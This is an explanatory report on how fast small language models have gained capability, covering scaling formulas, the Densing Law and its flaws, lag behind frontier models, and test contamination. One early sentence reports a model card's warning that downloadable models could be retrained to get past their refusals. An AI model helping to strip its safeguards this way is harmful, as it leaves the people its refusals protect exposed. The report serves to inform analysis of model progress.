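# Whether small language models can keep gaining capability, and what would sustain the gains

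## What is a small language model, and what counts as a gain?

A small language model is a language model that runs on one consumer device, such as a phone, a laptop or a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. It can produce an answer, a proof or a computer program by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts; Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* calls them "adjustable knobs". In 2026, a small model has up to about 40 billion parameters, or under about 10 billion if it runs on a phone. Large models commonly have hundreds of billions, and the largest have more than a trillion.

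Small models matter first because they are cheap to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, puts the cost of serving a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that for a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Small models also let a bank keep customer data on its own premises, as PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* points out. Capable small models can also run outside their makers' control. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, warns that attackers could retrain them to get past their refusals and that OpenAI could not revoke access.

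### Tokens, training and compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models on 16.2 billion words of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to make the correct tokens more probable. Post-training then makes the model useful. OpenAI pretrained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, then post-trained them on problems from mathematics, coding, science and other fields using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Through this post-training, the models learned to generate reasoning tokens, the text in which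 a model works through a problem before answering. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, generates more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. Developers of small models often add distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher".

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and a short rule estimates it. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so producing a prediction costs about 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards costs about twice that. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token, or

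C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion times 1.4 trillion is about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The rule is only approximate: for Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³.

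In many recent models, N can mean either total or active parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of them into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, each such layer has 32 experts and the router picks 4, so only 3.6 billion of the model's 20.9 billion parameters are active for each token. Compute depends on the active parameters, but memory depends on the total because the router may pick any expert for the next token. Confusing the two counts can make compute estimates badly wrong. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports that a large model from Thinking Machines Lab has 975 billion total parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations with active parameters and 24 times as many with total parameters.

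Published counts also differ in whether they include the parameters in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left them out, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. The choice matters more for smaller models. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back hold 1.16 billion parameters in each gpt-oss model, 1% of the larger model's total and between 5 and 6% of the smaller's.

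### How much memory a model takes

To find how many bytes a model's parameters take up, multiply the number of parameters by the bits used for each and divide by eight. At 16 bits each, 27 billion parameters take 54 GB, far more than a phone or a gaming graphics card holds. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At exactly 4 bits, the same model would take 13.5 GB, though PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a company announcement, gives 18 GB for a good 4-bit version. Quantized versions commonly keep some parts at higher precision.

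OpenAI stores the experts in gpt-oss-20b, about 19.1 billion parameters, at 4.25 bits each, which comes to 10.2 GB. If the remaining 1.8 billion parameters stay at 16 bits, they add 3.6 GB. The total is about 13.7 GB, or 12.8 GiB in the binary units that computers use for memory, which matches the file size OpenAI lists.

Besides its parameters, a running model keeps in memory the intermediate results for every token in its context (the text it is currently working on) so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, so a model that reasons at length needs more memory than the same model giving short replies.

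### Where "small" ends

There is no agreed upper limit on the size of a small language model. *SLM-Bench* (2025) sets it at 7 billion parameters and *Less Is More* (2026) at 3 billion, while *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) mentions frameworks that set it at 1 billion. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) calls everything below 3 billion "tiny". Fixed limits also go out of date as devices improve. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* instead defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. Most models under 10 billion parameters met that definition in 2025.

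Two organisations that measure small models have defined the device test precisely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tests whether a model fits entirely in the memory of the best gaming graphics card on sale. It allows 0.54 bytes per parameter (typical for 4-bit versions), 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token context and 2 GiB for overhead. On those assumptions, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, with 24 GB, holds a model of about 27 billion parameters, and the newer RTX 5090, with 32 GB, holds one of about 40 billion. Epoch therefore set its limits at 28 and 40 billion. These limits are generous for models that reason at length, because a 20,000-token output would increase the cache to 15 GiB by Epoch's estimate. On the same arithmetic, the RTX 5090 would then hold only about 25 billion parameters.

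Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has a benchmark for models that can run on phones. Its *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* accepts models with any number of parameters, as long as the quantized model and the cache for an 8,000-token context fit in 8 GB. When the benchmark launched, the largest models that ran on an iPhone 17 Pro had 9 billion parameters and took up 6.9 GB, according to the company's *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026). Of the 41 eligible versions it scored, 8 did not run successfully on that phone.

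The two definitions can classify the same model very differently. PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to just over 1 bit per parameter, or 3.9 GB. By parameter count, it is near the largest size an RTX 4090 can hold at 4 bits. But it takes less memory than several models with a third of its parameters, and it counts as phone-sized if its cache fits in the remaining 4 GB.

### The loss formula

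Researchers who want to know how far a model of a given size can improve usually start from its loss. For each token of a text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take the negative logarithm of that probability. The average over the text is the loss, and lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with

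L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and A, B, α and β are positive fitted constants. E is the irreducible part of the loss, which remains because even an ideal model could not guess every next word. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as D grows.

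Because these penalties add, training a small model on more data while holding N fixed lowers only the last term, and the loss approaches a floor of E + A/N^α. That floor applies only to one way of training, since a better architecture or cleaner text can change the constants.

Forecasts from the formula should be treated with some caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to training runs that used less compute and used it to predict the loss of runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula also describes only pretraining loss, not the effects of post-training, and a given drop in loss does not translate into a fixed number of points on an exam.

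### What "improving" can mean

People who say that small models are improving may mean any of three things. The first is that a smaller model now gets a score that used to take a larger one. The usual measure of this is capability density, which is the size a reference model would need to match the score (the effective parameter size) divided by the model's actual size. The Densing Law is an empirical claim that the best density among released models doubles about every 3.5 months. The second meaning is that the best model of a fixed size scores higher than before. The third is that small models trail the frontier (the most capable models of any size) by less time than before. Epoch puts this lag at 6 to 12 months on average for models that fit on a gaming card.

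An invented example shows how small models can improve on some of these measures while falling further behind the frontier. In January 2024, the best 8-billion-parameter model scores 50 on a test, nine months after a frontier model first did. The best frontier model by then scores 70. Two years later, a 4-billion-parameter model scores 50 and the best 8-billion-parameter model scores 65. A score of 50 now takes half the parameters, and the best score at 8 billion parameters has risen by 15 points. But the frontier had passed 65 before January 2024, so the 8-billion-parameter model's lag has grown from nine months to more than two years.

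The lag can also shorten even if models of a given size haven't improved. Suppose a new gaming card can hold a model with 40 billion parameters, while the old one could hold only 28 billion. The best model people can run at home is then larger and scores higher, and it may well be closer to the frontier. Epoch's size limits rose in just this way, and Epoch lists better graphics cards among the causes of the trend it reports.

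Small models can improve by reaching the same score with fewer parameters or by scoring higher at the same size. These gains usually occur together, but they may not when scores are near a test's maximum. If the best 8-billion-parameter model already scores 98 out of 100, models of that size can gain at most two more points, but a 4-billion-parameter model could still reach 98.

All of these claims also depend on the test and on how long the model may run. In Artificial Analysis's phone benchmark, LFM2.5-2.6B, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, scored 63 and the reasoning version of Qwen3.5 9B scored 61 when both were limited to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, both scored 64. Part of the smaller model's score came from declining to answer questions where the larger one guessed wrong, and without that component Qwen3.5 9B would have ranked higher.

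### Parameter efficiency and compute efficiency

Parameter efficiency is how capable a model is relative to the number of parameters that someone must store and run. Compute efficiency is how capable it is relative to the compute used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues improved both with Chinchilla, which used about the same training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests because Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on.

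That kind of double gain ends once model and data are in balance, at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer whose users will run the model on their own phones has other constraints, and may train a small model far past the ratio, which is called overtraining. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that, because of hardware limits, researchers tended to train smaller models for longer than was compute-efficient.

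A training budget of 7.7 × 10²³ operations is enough to train an 80-billion-parameter model on 1.6 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It is also enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter. The larger model should reach a lower loss, so it makes better use of the training compute. But the smaller model should beat another 8-billion-parameter model trained on similar text at 20 tokens per parameter, and it can fit on a phone with its weights stored at 4 bits each. This gain in parameter efficiency takes 100 times as much training compute as the 8-billion-parameter model trained at the lower ratio.

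Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison because their apparent efficiency depends on whether we count active or total parameters. Epoch notes that they outperform dense models with the same number of active parameters but underperform dense models with the same total number.

Compute at the time of use is a separate measure, because it also depends on how many tokens a model generates. Over one pass of the phone benchmark, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5 9B generated 74.5 million tokens, while Google's Gemma 4 E4B generated 5.2 million and scored within two points of it. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, a dense 4-billion-parameter model that generates 10,000 tokens for an answer uses twice as much compute as a dense 40-billion-parameter model that needs 500.

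## How fast have small models improved?

Small models have improved quickly since early 2023, but the speed depends heavily on the test. On a hard science exam, the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three to five months in 2025 and early 2026. On broader exams of academic knowledge, it halved roughly every five to seven months. The best-known estimate, 3.5 months, comes from the Densing Law, which derives it from a chain of fitted curves.

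### How the Densing Law works

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares models of very different sizes on a single scale by estimating each model's effective parameter size.

They started by training six small reference models, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on the training text of a phone-sized model called MiniCPM-3-4B. They used several amounts of text, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted the resulting losses with

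L = aN^−α + bD^−β

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. This is close to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, without the irreducible term E. But L here covers only the answers to test questions. For each question, Xiao and colleagues took a written-out line of reasoning that ends in the correct answer, and computed how improbable the model found that text. Most tests come without worked reasoning, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write it.

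The next step is to turn loss into a test score. The reference models were no use for this, because most of them scored no better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues instead took well-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 family, with half a billion to tens of billions of parameters, and fitted their scores with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

S is the score, and c, γ, l and d are fitted constants. γ is negative because scores fall as loss rises. The curve is flat at both ends, so a model with a very high loss scores about what guessing would give, and one with a very low loss comes close to the maximum. When fitted on models below 4 billion parameters as a check, the curve predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

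They then run both curves backwards. Given a model's score S, the sigmoid yields the loss that a model with that score should have:

L̂ = l − (1/γ) ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

The loss formula then yields the size of the reference model that would reach this loss. Because loss also depends on the amount of training text, they fix D at D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

N̂ = ((L̂ − bD₀^−β) / a)^(−1/α)

A model's capability density, ρ = N̂/N, is its effective parameter size N̂ divided by its actual size N, where N̂ is the size of a reference model that would score equally well. MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3, so it scores about as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would. Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, has a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would match it. The 12-billion figure is an extrapolation, because the largest reference model that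 Xiao and colleagues built had 0.83 billion parameters and was trained on about 50 billion tokens.

Finally, they plotted each model's density against its release date and fitted a line through the record-holders:

ln(ρmax) = At + B

Here ρmax is the highest density among models released so far, and t is the number of days since Llama-1's release. If the logarithm of ρmax rises linearly with t, ρmax grows exponentially and doubles every (ln 2)/A days. Their fit gave A ≈ 0.0073, or a doubling every 95 days. In their summary they round A to 0.007, which gives 99 days, hence the figure of 3.3 months.

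### The 2024 and 2025 estimates

The December 2024 version covered 29 open models and five tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many academic subjects), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). All 29 were base models, which have only been through pretraining. Xiao and colleagues left out post-trained models because the extra training data may resemble the test questions. The estimate therefore excludes gains from teaching models to reason at length before they answer, which account for much of the progress since late 2024.

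Xiao and colleagues illustrate the law with two models. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, roughly matched Mistral-7B, released the previous September, with about 35% of the parameters. The parameter count needed for that performance therefore halved one and a half times in 127 days, or once every 84 days. The researchers attribute most of the growth in density to more and cleaner training text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. The very largest models did not set the density records, because developers can rarely afford to train them as thoroughly as small ones. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, was among the best open models of its time but did not set a density record.

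Xiao and colleagues also report that density grew faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The growth rate A rose from about 0.0048, a doubling every 144 days, to 0.0073. They attribute the increase to more investment and to the many good open models that other researchers could build on. This comparison uses only MMLU, because most open models from before Llama-1 score close to zero on the full set of tests.

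The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 with more data. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, and the doubling time is now about 3.5 months. Compounded over three years, the revision from 3.3 to 3.5 months reduces the total gain from a factor of about 1,900 to about 1,250.

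Better chips add little to this rate. Xiao and colleagues assume that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 2.1 years. Combining this with their density trend, they estimate that the effective size of the best model a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days, compared with 99 days from better models alone. If they are right, nearly all the improvement on a phone or laptop comes from better models.

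They also estimate that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance halved about every 2.6 months. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in December 2022, and by August 2024 Google charged $0.075 for a model that outperformed it. But price doesn't closely track model size, because sellers set it and better serving software also lowers it.

### Who made the estimate

Five of the paper's ten authors list an affiliation with ModelBest, a Beijing company that grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory and develops small models, including the MiniCPM series, for phones, cars and PCs. A sixth author, Zhiyuan Liu, lists Tsinghua, but KrASIA's *ModelBest's on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones* names him as ModelBest's co-founder and chief scientist.

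ModelBest has a considerable financial interest in the idea that small models improve quickly. Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) reports that the company began preparing for a stock market listing in August 2026, and KrASIA reports a valuation of more than 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion). Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* presents the law as one of the company's technical achievements.

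The estimate also relies on ModelBest's own data and models. The reference models were trained on MiniCPM-3-4B's training text, the sigmoid comes from MiniCPM-3 models, and MiniCPM-3-4B is one of the two models, along with Google's Gemma-2-9B, that the paper singles out for a density of about 3. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but an independent estimate using a different reference would be very useful.

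*Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, but it takes that figure and the count of 29 models from Xiao and colleagues, so it isn't an independent estimate. Its own experiments test whether larger models get worse at spotting cyberattacks and don't track density over time. One outside assessment, the online post *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, calls the Densing Law paper "very suspect" but leaves the reasons for a possible follow-up.

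### How far small models trail the frontier

Measuring how far small models trail the frontier is simpler, because it needs no reference models. Epoch AI's figure, published in August 2025, is 6 to 12 months. It is based on four measures: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Artificial Analysis's combined index, and LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer.

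In Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. Alibaba's Qwen models set many of the records for small models from 2025 on, and a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 in July 2025. The lag on this measure was just under eight months. Epoch warns that it may be somewhat longer in everyday use, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

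In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* restated the result as "a year or less." The policy implication it drew was that whatever frontier models can do is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, within a year.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated the measure in 2026. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of its work on downloadable models, runs to the end of October 2026 and has nothing newer on consumer hardware. In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open models of any size had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, but most of those models are far too big for a gaming card.

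Epoch's other data still allow a rough update using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total parameters, is under Epoch's 40-billion limit. Its hosted version came out in late February 2026 and scored 144.9. According to Epoch's table of frontier models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached 147.1 on 16 April. That puts the small model 10 to 11 months behind the frontier, near the top of the 2025 range.

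This is only one model, and its score is uncertain. Epoch's interval runs from 141.0 to 151.4, which puts the lag anywhere from about 3 to 14 months. The best small model of the time may also have been a little closer to the frontier, since Qwen reports that its dense 27-billion-parameter model from the same generation outscored the 35-billion one on nearly every test of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. On GPQA Diamond alone, the lag in spring 2026 was about nine months. Qwen3.6-27B scored 87.8 in April 2026, and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 87 the previous July. So there is no clear sign that small models caught up with the frontier or fell further behind between mid-2025 and early 2026. The frontier's index score rose by 14 points a year over this period, so small models had to improve about as fast to stay the same distance behind.

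### Scores at a fixed size

A lag can shrink because people buy bigger graphics cards, so it helps to compare models of the same size. Epoch's table includes Microsoft Phi models with about 14 billion parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%, Phi-3 medium scored 33.0% in April 2024. Phi-4 scored 57.5% that December, and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 68.9% in April 2025.

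Qwen's 2026 models come in other sizes, but the smaller ones already do better than this. survival8's *Qwen 3.5* (2026) reports that Qwen released four phone-sized models in early March 2026. According to Qwen, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 81.7 on GPQA Diamond and the 4-billion one scored 76.2. For the larger sizes, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports a score of 87.8 in April 2026. The table compares these scores with those of the best or typical models of earlier years.

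| Parameters | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 billion | Llama 3 8B: 30.0 (April) | EXAONE-Deep-7.8B: 62.6 (March) | Qwen3.5-9B: 81.7 (March) |
| 14 billion | Phi-3 medium: 33.0 (April); Phi-4: 57.5 (December) | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus: 68.9 (April) | – |
| 27–32 billion | Gemma 2 27B: 36.0 (June) | EXAONE 4.0 32B: 74.0 (July) | Qwen3.6-27B: 87.8 (April) |

The 2024 and 2025 scores come from Epoch's table and the 2026 scores from Qwen, and the two sources don't always agree. Epoch lists gpt-oss-20b at 62.0, while Qwen lists it at 71.5. The gap is smaller for a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which Epoch lists at 71.0 and Qwen at 73.4. Differences in how long a model may reason could explain the gaps. Even if Qwen's figures run 10 points high, Qwen3.5-9B would score about 72, which is still higher than Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, a model with about half again as many parameters.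 Comparing models within Qwen's table avoids the problem. In that table, Qwen3.5-9B scores 8 points higher than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which is seven months older and three times its size.

Among models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers fell from 64% to 26% in the 13 months to July 2025, then to 12% in the next nine months. It halved about every ten months in the first period and every eight or nine in the second. Scores rose by 38 points in the first period and only 14 in the second, but a model that already got 74% right had less left to gain. These rates are rough because they combine two sources, but they don't suggest a slowdown up to April 2026.

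Google's Gemma models show a similar rise on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 2 27B scored 57 in June 2024, and Gemma 3 27B scored 67 in March 2025. Gemma 4 31B, a slightly larger model released in April 2026, scored 85.2. That last score comes from a table of Qwen's results, which Mirai reproduces alongside its compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B. In the same table, Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 4.5 scores only 89.5, so MMLU-Pro can't measure much more improvement.

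Some tests still show large gains between models whose exam scores are nearly the same. Qwen3.5-27B and its successor Qwen3.6-27B are the same size and score 86.1 and 86.2 on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives a model tasks to carry out on a computer's command line, the score rose from 41.6 to 59.3.

### Parameters needed for a fixed score

If capability density doubles every 3.5 months, the number of parameters needed for a given score should halve in the same time, or fall about 11-fold a year. This prediction can be tested without the fitted curves. Meta's LLaMA-65B, the largest Llama-1 model, scored 63.4 on MMLU in February 2023. Three years is 10.3 halving periods, so a model with about 52 million parameters should have matched that score by February 2026.

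No Qwen model comes near that. The team's smallest 2026 model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 15 times as many parameters and still falls below the line. Qwen reports that it scores 48.5 on MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with corrected questions, or 59.5 with reasoning. The smallest Qwen model above the line is Qwen3-1.7B, from April 2025, which scores 64.4 even without reasoning.

Going from 65 billion to 1.7 billion parameters in 26 months is a 38-fold reduction, or 5.3 halvings, about one every five months. The journal version of the Densing Law covers the same 26 months, and its rate would give a reduction of about 170-fold, to 380 million parameters. The actual reduction has since fallen further behind that rate, because 11 months later Qwen's next smaller model still hadn't reached the score.

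The comparison favors the newer models because LLaMA-65B was a base model while the Qwen models are post-trained, and because faulty questions lower scores less on MMLU-Redux than on MMLU. However, another developer may have reached the score with fewer than 1.7 billion parameters, which would shorten the halving time.

The same test works for other scores. In the table, the longer halving time assumes that no model smaller than those listed as reaching the score had reached it by March 2026. The shorter one assumes that another model, barely larger than the one that fell short, had also reached it.

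| Score held fixed | Starting model | Smallest model that reached it | Smaller model that fell short | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, about 63 | LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | Qwen3-1.7B (64.4) | Qwen3.5-0.8B (59.5) | 5.7–6.9 months |
| MMLU-Pro, about 54 | Phi-3 medium (14 billion), April 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B (56.5) | Qwen3.5-0.8B (42.3) | 5.4–7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, about 61 | DeepSeek R1 Distill (33 billion), January 2025 | Hunyuan 4B (61.1) | Qwen3.5-2B (51.6) | 3.3–4.5 months |

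The pace is close to the Densing Law's on GPQA Diamond and about half as fast on the two broader exams. But the GPQA result covers only 13 months, and most of the change came early. The size needed to reach the same score fell from 33 billion to 4.2 billion parameters between January and August 2025, halving about every two months. Seven months later, Qwen's 2-billion-parameter model was still almost 10 points short of that score. GPQA Diamond has just 198 questions, so chance alone can easily move a score by three or four points.

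Small models have improved this quickly partly because they now write out long reasoning before answering. Qwen3-1.7B scores 56.5 on MMLU-Pro with reasoning and 40.2 without it. When models have to answer directly, the smallest Qwen model that matches Phi-3 medium is Qwen3.5-2B, which came out almost a year after Qwen3-1.7B. Some of the apparent reduction in parameters therefore comes from using more computation for each answer.

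The Densing Law gives a faster rate than the MMLU comparison, and a likely reason is that its record-holders have different scores. When the score is fixed, so is the effective size, and density can rise only if the actual models shrink. When scores can rise too, a few extra points can correspond to a much larger effective size on the fitted curves. How far to trust that conversion is a separate question. The mix of tests doesn't explain the faster rate, since Xiao and colleagues found the same slope, 0.0073, when they used MMLU alone.

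An equal score on one test does not mean that two models are equally capable. Hunyuan 4B comes within a point of the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA Diamond, but in Epoch's table it trails by 22 points on MMLU-Pro, 52 to 74.

A more recent case is Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba Cloud compares with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion total parameters released two months earlier. The smaller model scored higher on every major coding test in the comparison, including SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix (77.2 to 76.2), and SkillsBench (48.2 to 30.0). By total parameters, that is a 15-fold reduction in two months, far faster than the Densing Law's rate. But the larger model uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, while the smaller one uses all 27 billion, so the newer model saves memory but not computation. It also scored lower on tests that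 depend more on knowledge, such as SuperGPQA (66.0 to 70.4), which covers graduate-level material from many fields. Open models of a given size have not been improving at all on a test made up purely of facts, according to *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*.

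## How much of the measured improvement is real?

Most of the improvement seems to be real. Small models have also gained on questions published after they were trained, and the score inflation researchers have measured on one popular math test is much smaller than the gains. But the Densing Law's doubling time of 3.5 months is hard to trust, and scores on some tests partly reflect questions the models had seen before.

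### Why effective size can grow without limit

Xiao and colleagues convert a model's score into a loss L̂, then work out how large a reference model would have to be to reach that loss after training on D₀ = 1 trillion tokens. Their loss formula can be rearranged as

aN̂^−α = L̂ − bD₀^−β

The left side is the penalty for finite size. It shrinks towards zero as the reference model grows, but it never gets there. So no reference model, however large, can reach a loss of bD₀^−β, which is the penalty for having seen only 1 trillion tokens. Call this floor F. The effective size is then

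N̂ = (a / (L̂ − F))^(1/α)

As L̂ falls towards F, the denominator goes to zero and N̂ goes to infinity. Below F, the formula has no solution.

Real models can reach such losses because their developers can train on more than 1 trillion tokens. Llama-3 was already trained on 15 trillion. Making a reference model bigger is a very poor substitute for training it on more text, so only an enormous one can match a model trained on 15 or 20 trillion tokens. If a model were trained on 250 trillion, there might be no reference model large enough to match it.

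An invented example shows how this distorts the trend. Suppose α is 1/3, the floor F is 0.40, and three models of the same size have losses of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.425. Each step halves the distance to the floor, so each multiplies density by 2³, or 8, even though the second step reduces loss by only half as much as the first. If the reference models had seen more text (a larger D₀), so that F was 0.30, the step from 0.50 to 0.45 would multiply density by only about 2.4. The doubling time therefore depends on the choice of D₀, which is unrelated to how good the newer models are.

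The breakdown happens at an ordinary test score. Putting F into the sigmoid gives

S* = c / (1 + e^(−γ(F − l))) + d

which is below the curve's maximum, c + d. A model scoring just under S* has a huge density, and one scoring above it has no defined density at all.

It isn't clear how much this affected the published estimates. The densest models in the December 2024 version had densities of only about 3, which suggests that they were still some way from the floor. But the location of the floor is uncertain, because the reference models were trained on at most about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of D₀. The problem should get worse as developers train on more text.

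This objection doesn't change the ranking of models, since a higher density at the same size still means a higher score. It also doesn't affect comparisons at a fixed score, because both models then have the same effective size, which cancels out. The halving times of roughly five to seven months on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are therefore more trustworthy than the Densing Law's rate.

Another way to avoid effective size is to compare models by their training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from thousands of post-trained open models to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. It then checks how many models from the following months exceeded that score. Up to March 2025, the top 2% score for a given amount of compute barely changed on four of six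 tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but it kept rising on competition math. On most of these tests, small models seem to have improved largely because developers used more compute to pretrain them. This is still a real gain for someone running a model on a phone.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can make a score worthless in extreme cases. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, on the questions of several public tests. GPT-2 then scored about 98 on NQ-Open, a test of short factual questions, compared with 82.9 for the best model on the public leaderboard.

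Xiao and colleagues concede that leaving out post-trained models doesn't solve the problem, because many developers now mix post-training data into pretraining. They plan to use newly written tests in future.

A new test can reveal contamination if its questions are as hard as the old test's and no model has seen them. A model that can solve such problems should score about the same on both tests, while one that has memorized answers should do worse on the new one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran this check on GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write a new set, GSM1k, without help from language models, and kept 1,205 problems that matched the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

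The new problems seem to have matched the old ones well. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new test may have been slightly easier.

The table gives some of the scores, in percent. The last column is the drop in score when the researchers used a different prompt with different worked examples.

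| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Phi-3 mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

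The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time showed almost no drop. The figures for individual models are imprecise, since changing the prompt shifted several of them by three or four points.

The inflation changed some rankings. Phi-2 narrowly beat Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, 56.6 to 55.2, but lost to it on GSM1k, 50.4 to 54.4. Phi-2 still came within four points on problems that weren't in its training data, with less than a twenty-fifth of the parameters. Most of the improvement between model generations also appeared on GSM1k. The Llama 3 8B base model scored 36 points higher than the Llama 2 7B base model on GSM8K and 33 points higher on GSM1k.

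Leaked questions probably aren't the only cause of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also collect training data that resembles the test, or pick whichever version of a model scores best on it. Either would raise the score without any test questions appearing in the training data.

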